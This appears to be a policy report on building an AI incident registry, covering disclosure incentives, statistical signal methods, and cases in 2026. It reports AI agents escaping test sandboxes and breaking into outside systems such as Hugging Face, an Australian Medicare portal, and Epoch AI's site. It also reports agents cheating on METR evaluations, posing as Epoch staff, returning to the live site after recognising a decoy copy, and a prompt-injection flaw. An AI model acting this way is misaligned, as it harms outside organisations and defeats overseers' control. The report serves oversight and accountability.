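In a second experiment, Russo and colleagues simulated a growing database by training the model on the oldest 571 reports in their training set, then adding four more batches in date order. Accuracy rose from 92.1 to 95.3 per cent overall but fell to 88.3 per cent after the third batch. They call the improvement consistent, which overstates it. New reports can make the matching worse for a time, so editors would have to keep checking the results.

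Every report in these tests belonged to an incident already in the database, so the tests do not show whether the software can recognise a new event, which is often harder. The software also does not use dates, sources or tags, and Russo and colleagues have not yet tried it in the editors' daily work.

The wording of reports on containment failures may not reliably show whether they describe the same event. Reports of Anthropic's three intrusions into real organisations would probably read much alike, although the events were separate. Hugging Face and OpenAI gave very different first accounts of a single event, and they connected the accounts through stolen credentials and a server name. A registry would need to store such technical identifiers confidentially and search them as well as the text.

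McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed that the AIID record an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the two have similar causes, harms and systems. Editors can then record many similar cases without investigating each one in depth. McGregor and her colleagues also proposed a category of "issues" for harms that have not yet happened, much like the OECD's hazards. They expected regulators in different jurisdictions to draw the line between incidents and issues in different places.

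Grouping cases makes a database easier to use, but it complicates counting. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that had mishandled conversations about self-harm, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of harmful conversations described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from three 2025 entries that were general accounts covering many people. A registry therefore has to state which unit it is counting.

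### Recording the cause

The OECD's form has a field for how an AI system relates to an incident but none for how sure the reporter is. Drug safety offers a model for such a field. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation that works with it, grade the link between a drug and a patient's reaction as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two more categories cover cases that need more data and reports that nobody can assess. The grade depends on timing, on other possible explanations, and on what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug.

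A registry could grade AI incidents in a similar way and keep the grade separate from severity. A death that a family blames on a chatbot is serious even if the evidence about the chatbot's role is weak.

Incidents with AI agents need especially detailed evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it meets. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Here the term describes observable behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

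The Hugging Face breach had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, flaws in Artifactory gave the agents a route to the internet, and the agents misunderstood how the scorer worked. Each cause suggests a different fix, and a record that read only "agent escaped test environment" would omit all three.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a report should include and what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report should give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, non-sensitive settings such as random seeds, and the relevant parts of the activity log, with private data removed. It should also list the agent's tools, their versions and what each allowed the agent to do. The company should keep complete logs, a record of changes to each model version, and details of each tool's state before and after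 the event. With this material, investigators could run the agent again under the same conditions and see whether the incident recurs.

Public information about an AI incident is often not enough to establish its cause. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data. Public advisories on the flaw, called EchoLeak, explained what could happen but not why. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning could help investigators decide between these explanations, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

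Logs must also be kept until somebody looks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would be too short for a case like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic noticed about two months later.

### What a test result has to state

Capability findings are hard to compare because they depend partly on the tester's choices. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers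 couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts. R&D World gives all three results:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
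| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. The top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

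Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a registry that recorded only the 11.3-hour figure might have treated Sol as unremarkable. The cheating also mattered. About two weeks after METR published its results, agents attacked Hugging Face while cheating on a different test, and some of them ran on Sol.

To make a finding usable by other people, the tester has to state at least five things:

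- the exact version of the model. METR tested both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, apparently without its usual restrictions.
- the tools, including the agent software and any access to the internet.
- which safeguards were on or off. A test without them measures the most a model can do, while a test with them is closer to what an ordinary user could obtain.
- the effort spent, such as the number of attempts, the computing budget and the testers' time. Ezell and colleagues note that agents can do better when they make repeated attempts or reason for longer.
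- the scoring rule, including the treatment of cheating and the results under the main alternatives.

The OECD's form has a field for the version, but none for safeguards, testing effort or scoring. Effort matters most when a test finds nothing, since failing to elicit a dangerous ability in a brief test is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A registry should also record who could change the text before publication. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because it drew on sensitive information.

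When two findings differ on any of these points, staff should keep both results and their test conditions. Converting them to a single score would require assumptions that the tests do not support.

### Counts and the amount of use

Even a complete and well-matched list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count mixes three quantities:

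reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harms reported stays the same, the number of reports rises by 50% even though each use is safer. Gailmard and colleagues describe the same problem in adverse-event systems. Without knowing how widely people use a model, or how often they enter a given type of prompt, policymakers cannot estimate the probability of harm.

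*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is growing much faster. That could mean harm per use has fallen, or that a smaller share of harms is reported as AI becomes more ordinary and less newsworthy. The incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies prevented and unproven claims in lawsuits, while the index of use combines numbers of users, volumes of text and spending. The paper therefore claims to show only the direction of the trend.

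Shares of press coverage are an even less direct measure of risk. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 clusters and identifies themes whose share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. A declining share does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. In an invented example, if privacy accounted for 30 of 100 reports one year and 45 of 300 the next, its share would fall from 30% to 15% even though the number of privacy reports rose by half.

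*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that also draws on the news, uses different categories from the OECD's 14 clusters, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. Nearly 20 per cent of RiskNet's incidents involve a lack of capability or robustness, and 18 per cent fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. These figures are useful for finding cases to read, but they describe what journalists covered.

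Mengesha and colleagues suggest first asking precisely how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group with a given opportunity for harm. For example, an analyst might ask how many conversations about self-harm between American users and chatbots in 2025 were harmful. The analyst then estimates harm and use separately, from direct measurements if they exist and from indirect measures or expert judgment if they do not. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

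Comparing two periods places the problem in one of four categories. It is "escalating" if harm per use rises while use grows or holds steady, and "mitigating" if harm per use falls or holds steady while use grows. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use is at least as harmful as before, and "receding" if harm per use falls and use does not grow. Trends too weak to distinguish are "unclassifiable". This approach needs only the direction of change, so it can work with incomplete reporting as long as the gaps stay roughly constant.

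### Phases borrowed from public health

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose something similar for a whole type of incident. Health agencies often have to act during an epidemic before they have reliable case numbers, so they decide which phase the disease has reached and choose measures to suit. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for AI incidents:

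1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, with incidents growing faster than use and no effective controls
4. endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high rate
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

The researchers tested whether press reports about self-driving cars in California could identify the phase. State law requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, so official records provide an unusually good check on the press reports. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID had zero to four such incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22.

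The two monthly series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match either. When Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each series by the same rules, the phases agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Press reports were a very poor guide to when collisions rose or fell, even for a technology that journalists follow closely.

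The number of press-reported incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. This could mean the cars became safer, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. To illustrate, they read the AIID's entries on self-driving cars and picked out Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These events matched some important changes in the official data. But they had already analysed that data, so this was not a blind test of expert judgement.

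Their second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. They estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project's popularity among programmers is only loosely related to how many deepfakes people make with it. After they adjusted for estimated use and media attention, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count did, and it stayed high for the next 43 months. The six-phase rules gave the label "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers preferred "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced the risk.

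Such labels can spread quickly. In 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported the claim as the finding of a study. A registry would have more authority than a blog, so its staff would need to state the evidence for every label they published.

### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

Overlap between two lists can help staff estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For incidents, the formula is

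N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are on both. The second list includes 12 of the first list's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also includes 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 are on neither list. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. A standard version of the calculation for small samples gives about 97, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 65 to 129.

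The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Two lists built from the same newspapers violate this assumption. If they shared 20 incidents instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 60, only ten more than the 50 different incidents they would contain. The lists would seem nearly complete because both had missed the same incidents. The AIID and the OECD's monitor both start from the news, so an estimate based on their overlap would probably be too low.

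Missed matches have the opposite effect. If staff failed to match four of the 12 shared incidents, m would be eight and the estimate would rise to 150. Both lists must also use the same definition and cover the same period.

A registry would do better to compare sources that learn of incidents in different ways, such as developers' reports and victims' reports. Even then, the method cannot count incidents that have no chance of appearing on one of the lists. For example, victims' reports will never include a containment failure that harmed no outsider.

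### Signals from drug safety

Drug-safety agencies often don't know how many people took a drug. They can still check whether one type of reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. The proportional reporting ratio divides the share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction by the corresponding share for all other drugs.

Applied to AI, again with invented numbers, a registry might hold 60 reports about Model A, of which 12 involve break-ins to outside systems. Of 400 reports about other models, 20 involve break-ins. The ratio is

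(12 / 60) ÷ (20 / 400) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

This gives staff a reason to investigate Model A, but it does not show that Model A is four times as likely to break into something. Suppose people used Model A in 60 million sessions and the other models in 100 million. Both would then have 0.2 reported break-ins per million sessions, and the ratio would be high only because Model A had fewer reports of other kinds.

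The ratio is also sensitive to mistakes and publicity. If the 12 reports described only four events, each reported three times, removing the duplicates would reduce the ratio to about 1.5. If an accident with another model prompted 80 more reports of break-ins, the ratio for Model A would drop to just under 1, and staff might overlook it.

VigiBase, the WHO's global database of suspected side effects, uses this kind of comparison on tens of millions of reports. National drug-safety centres supply the reports, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains the database. Standard dictionaries give each drug and reaction an agreed name, so a report from one country can be compared with one from another. The centre's main measure, called the information component, compares the number of reports received with the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated:

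information component = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

In the invented example, 32 of the 460 reports involve break-ins, so staff would expect about 4.2 among Model A's 60. They observed 12, which gives a value of about 1.4. A value of zero means the observed number equals the expected one. Adding 0.5 to both numbers prevents very small counts from causing too many alarms. For example, a single report where staff expected 0.1 is ten times the expected number, but adding 0.5 to both reduces the ratio to 2.5.

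A high value only prompts assessors to review a drug and a reaction. They read the individual reports, look for duplicates and other explanations, and check what doctors already know about the drug. If they still suspect a link, the centre informs the national authorities, which decide whether to change a warning label or restrict the drug.

Outside researchers can also find signals if they have access to the data. The FDA publishes its database of adverse events for this purpose. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and some findings led to changes in drug labels.

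An AI registry could easily adopt these calculations but would have more trouble deciding which reports concern the same product. A medicine usually keeps the same active ingredient for years, while a developer can change a model without changing the product's name. Two reports filed a month apart under the same name may therefore concern different systems. Staff could calculate the ratio separately for each version if reporters filled in the version field, which is optional on the OECD's form.

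## What developers leave out

Developers usually know exactly which version of a model caused an incident, but they seldom publish it. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. By 30 October 2026 it had 59 entries, for events between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies gave the exact model and version in only 12 per cent of these incidents and fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

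Manifold has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Its ledger also covers only incidents that became public. An event that a company has kept secret for a year does not count towards the median, so the typical delay is probably longer than 70 days.

Faster disclosure is possible. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident during one of the institute's own cyber tests. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI told the public about a week later. However, it detected the incident while the agents were still active, whereas several companies found theirs only when they reviewed old logs.

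### What developers gain and lose by sharing

The victim of an AI agent usually sees only what the agent did to their systems. The developer has the agent's instructions, settings, full transcript and often its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. Its written reasoning showed the plan, but someone who saw only the final score might have thought the agent had succeeded.

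Developers also hold far more of this material than outsiders realise. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. Most of the other cases may be trivial, but nobody outside the two companies can check.

A company that shares a bad finding may face legal action over it. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, California and about a dozen other states are suing OpenAI over its safety measures, and California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face breach and seeks civil penalties. When OpenAI told Australia that an agent had broken into a government website, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone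 had committed a crime. Withholding a finding is legally risky too, since California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public.

Disclosure can harm a company's reputation even when its rivals behave worse. If customers only count published incidents, the developer that searches hardest and publishes most will look the most dangerous. Some secrecy is better justified, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and a detailed test result may show a competitor how to get the same ability out of its own model.

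A company that is candid about incidents gives others time to protect themselves and may earn some trust. Thezvi, who accuses OpenAI of "holding out on us", also credits it with responding faster and taking incidents more seriously since July. A company that publishes first can also explain the event in its own words, but OpenAI has not always published first. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

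### Why silence should look like bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies will disclose nearly everything without being required to, because outsiders treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981 about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

The argument can be applied to AI developers that each hold one test result, which outsiders would value anywhere from 0 (alarming) to 1 (reassuring), with every value equally likely. If all the developers kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5. Every developer with a better result would then gain by publishing. Outsiders would realise that the silent ones held results below 0.5, and would assume 0.25. Developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 would then publish too, lowering the assumed value for the rest to 0.125. This would continue until only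 a developer with the worst possible result had nothing to gain by publishing.

The conclusion depends on some demanding conditions:

- outsiders know that the developer has a result
- they can check what it publishes, or punish it for lying, since otherwise a developer with 0.1 would claim 0.9
- publishing costs nothing
- outsiders notice the silence and draw the harsh conclusion
- everyone agrees on which results are good

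### Dye's reply

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that outsiders know a result exists. He considered company managers who may or may not have news, and investors who cannot tell whether they do. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like one who has no news.

A simple version uses the same scale from 0 to 1, but a developer now holds a finding only with probability p. A developer without one cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a finding publishes it if its value is above some threshold t. The silent developers therefore include a share 1 − p with no finding, whose average value is 1/2, and a share pt with a finding below the threshold, whose average value is t/2. Outsiders who see silence assume the average for the whole group:

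[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer with a finding exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal this average. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Probability p that a developer holds a finding | Threshold t | Developers hiding a finding, out of 100 | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
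|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

If outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer ran its tests (p = 0.5), the developer hides the worst 41 per cent of findings. At p = 0.9, it hides the worst 24 per cent. Stronger evidence that the tests were run therefore reduces how much a developer can hide, but the most alarming findings stay secret as long as outsiders have some doubt.

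When the share of developers holding findings rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the number who hide them barely changes, because a smaller share of a larger group hides them. More testing therefore does not reduce concealment by itself, and it helps more to know who has tested. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers hold findings, and that a public list divides the 100 into two equal groups, one in which 90 per cent hold a finding and one in which 10 per cent do. The number of hidden findings falls from about 21 to about 13 without any extra testing.

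### Where AI companies differ

The theory assumes that everyone ranks findings on the same scale, but people disagree about how to rank dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. A safety official may read that as a warning, while a company that wants to test its own network may read it as a recommendation. Developers may therefore be willing to publish some alarming capability findings. They have less reason to publish containment failures, which do not attract buyers.

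Dye's model of disclosure assumes that managers know what information they have. An AI developer may unknowingly have a record of a break-in among billions of transcripts that no one has read, and outsiders cannot tell this from concealment.

Companies can also publish only part of a finding. For example, OpenAI's August report mentioned the agent that used a Hugging Face user's access token on 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts that month and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways to break in, though they saw no sign of a breach. OpenAI answered that it had disclosed the 13 May event. That was true, but the report did not mention the probing, which was the more useful warning. It is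 unclear whether OpenAI knew about the probing when it published the report.

Finally, a company can choose when to disclose and whom to tell. It can inform a victim privately months before the public hears anything, or wait until the news matters less. A theory in which a developer decides only once whether to publish or stay silent does not account for these choices.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during a test. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct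 what followed.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old agent activity that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address where members of the public report security problems. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had read program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

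Staff at Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the website offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

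Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, agreed in October that the company should have been much faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports his explanation that the review covered 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), with AI flagging material for people to examine. This reasonably explains the weeks before 12 August, but not the four weeks afterwards, when OpenAI's staff knew about the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". But Services Australia had logs that could help to validate them, and its staff, who later searched those logs to check whether OpenAI's account was complete, could have begun in August.

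Dye's theory explains OpenAI's delay better than its eventual decision to email Services Australia. The agency appears not to have noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could have stayed silent and seemed to have nothing to disclose. It may have expected to be found out. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, and volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, reported attempts to hack an Australian government website, which they had traced through the public records of a web-security service. This doesn't prove that fear of exposure prompted the email, and OpenAI may simply have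 thought it ought to tell the victim.

The Australian government was not eager for publicity either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, once the news was out, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, as apparently "entirely normal". But the documents tabled in November describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. A registry that received reports only from governments would sometimes get the milder account.

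### OpenAI's notification practice

OpenAI says it contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident. Lehane made this promise to Singapore in October, two days after one of its senior ministers, K. Shanmugam, said governments wanted details at once. Lehane did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

OpenAI said its review of old activity would start with cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted an online service, or in which their misbehaviour had harmed a third party's website or service. It lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account of what happened if the organisation chooses not to be. An Australian ministerial adviser cited news reports that OpenAI aimed to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" in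 six business days and those that needed a minor investigation in 12.

It is hard to hold OpenAI to these promises because only it knows when it became confident or when an incident was ready. A registry could instead ask for the date a person or program first flagged the event. Lehane rightly notes that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know immediately. A short first notice followed by a full report, as EU rules allow, would satisfy both.

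Letting victims decide whether to be named protects those whose systems still have unrepaired flaws. It also lets a victim and a developer who are both embarrassed agree to say very little. Anonymous summaries are hard to match with other reports, so registry staff would need the names in confidence even if the public never saw them.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. The company asked the agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' credentials and private test logs.

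Epoch noticed the activity while it was happening and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had put on the site. Trajectory discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, and agents reached its live systems again. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

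Both organisations published reports in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) covers three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory admitted that its procedures had been inadequate and that it had run experiments without consent.

Neither Epoch nor Trajectory could have hidden much from the other. Epoch had the server records but relied on Trajectory to identify the model. Trajectory had the transcripts and knew that Epoch had watched part of the attack. Each could expect the other to publish, and a flattering account would have looked bad beside a fuller one. In Dye's terms, p was 1, at least for the main facts.

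That probably encouraged candour, but one case is not enough to tell how much. Trajectory also had far fewer transcripts to read than OpenAI, and its business is studying misbehaving agents, so a striking result brings it attention as well as embarrassment. Google, which made the model, was a third party. Trajectory or Epoch evidently told it the results, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* notes that outsiders do not know whether Google improved its safeguards.

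### Nil reports

A registry cannot ensure that every developer has an outside counterpart like Epoch, but it can ask for nil reports, which are signed statements that the developer searched and found nothing reportable. Without a nil report, outsiders cannot distinguish a developer that searched and found nothing from one that never searched or one that found something and kept quiet. If asked for one, a developer that wants to hide a finding would have to lie in writing or conspicuously refuse to sign.

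An honest nil report can still be wrong. Anthropic (2026) explained that it used an AI agent for the July search that found its three intrusions because there was so much to read and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had signed a statement in July that it had nothing else to report, it would have been honestly mistaken.

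A useful nil report has to describe the search, including the records the developer covered, those it left out, the period and the method. The developer could also plant known examples in the logs and report how many the search found. Reading a random sample is not enough to rule out rare events. If staff read 3,000 of 141,000 transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 was bad, so there could still be about 140 bad transcripts.

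A small developer may be unable to afford a thorough search for incidents. Whoever signs the statement may be liable if it is false, and so will want a lawyer to narrow it, perhaps to a claim only that the company is "not aware" of any incident. A registry should refuse that wording, because a company can remain unaware of incidents by not searching.

### Registers of tests

A nil report covers the past, whereas developers would enter each major test in a register before they ran it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. An entry would give the model version, the type of test, who would run it and when it should end. If no result followed, registry staff would know that one probably existed and could ask for it. Such a register is the closest practical equivalent to raising p in Dye's formula.

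Registration could not cover everything. OpenAI's review alone covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so developers would have to register whole programmes of tests rather than individual runs. A developer could also run a test informally and register it only if the result looked harmless. Many containment failures happen during training or in tests of something else. The Medicare agent, for example, was looking up health statistics, so a register would have contained, at most, an entry about online research.

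The entries would be sensitive because they could reveal that an unreleased model exists and what its developer fears it can do. Registry staff might keep the details confidential and publish only how many tests each developer had registered and how many of those had results. Outsiders could then see that results were missing without learning much about the models.

### Evidence from outside the company

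A registry can compare the developer's account with reports from affected organisations. For example, NewCore, an agent-security company, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 failed attempts in five days to reach applications on its employees' accounts. Such reports require nothing from the developer, but victims may not want to discuss an intrusion. Attribution is also difficult, because volunteers can often show that agents visited a site but only the developer can confirm whose agents they were.

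In Dye's calculation, outside discovery also makes developers disclose less. Suppose p is 0.9 and volunteers expose half of the findings that developers try to hide. Silence then looks more innocent, because outsiders reason that a bad finding might already have come out, and the threshold rises from 0.24 to about 0.30. Fewer findings stay hidden overall, about 15 per cent, because half of the concealed ones come out anyway. Developers would disclose more only if exposure carried an extra penalty for having kept quiet. A registry could create one by recording who reported each incident first, since a long list of incidents found by outsiders would embarrass a developer.

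Employees can help a registry without revealing a test's result, by reporting that the test took place so that the registry's staff can ask the developer about it. Workers at Meta wrote more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, including one in which it read private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The public learned of the posts because Reuters reviewed them. Meta called the Signal access and the unprompted actions "isolated incidents" and blamed several of the reports on hallucination, meaning false statements by the model. Employees may see a problem without knowing its cause, so registry staff would have to treat their reports as leads. Few people may know about a given test, so even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it.

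Outside evaluators can read the evidence themselves, but on the developer's terms. Wijk and colleagues were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI investigating one incident. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A registry could hardly pay for many such investigations, and evaluators who accept free credits depend on the company's goodwill.

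Access can also end too soon. AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method of getting round its safeguards on dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not test the final version properly before the release. Evaluators who work inside a company all year might avoid this difficulty, though they would still need permission to tell a registry what they found. In December, thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of such "embedded" evaluators.

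### The incentive not to look

All these remedies put pressure on developers to disclose, and a developer can escape much of it by not looking for problems. This is a serious objection, but under Dye's formula developers also have a rather cynical reason to run tests, because they can publish good findings and hide bad ones. At p = 0.5, outsiders will on average value a developer with a finding at about 0.59, and one without a finding at 0.41.

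A perfect register of tests would remove that reason. Every result would become public, so the average for developers that tested would be 0.5. If outsiders assumed that an untested model was average, a developer that openly declined to test would also get 0.5. Tests cost money, and an alarming result might be used in a lawsuit, so the sensible commercial decision would be not to test.

A more encouraging case came in 2026, after the Hugging Face breach became public. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records and disclosed more incidents, although they could guess that the results would be unpleasant. But people already suspected that such incidents existed, so refusing to look would have seemed suspicious. A developer that has had no public accident is under less pressure to search its records and disclose what it finds.

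A registry can reduce the advantage developers gain from leaving models untested if it does not treat those models as average. It could list developers that have neither registered tests nor filed nil reports, and label their models "not assessed" rather than leave them out. If a developer doesn't mind being listed, only a government can make it run the tests. The registry could also record whether a developer found an incident through its own search, so that customers do not mistake a careful company for an unusually dangerous one.

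## Assessing risks alone and in combination

When a report reaches a registry, staff have to decide how serious it is. They would assess it first alone and then alongside other reports, because two findings that each look minor may be alarming together.

### A single report

Staff would judge four things about each report. Severity is how bad the harm was or could be, and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is how often the event happens in a given number of uses. Exposure is how many people, organisations or systems it could affect. The strength of the evidence depends on who saw what, and on whether anyone else can check it.

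Estimating the likelihood of an incident requires a count of uses as well as a count of incidents, and developers rarely publish both. Anthropic did so for its July search, which found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

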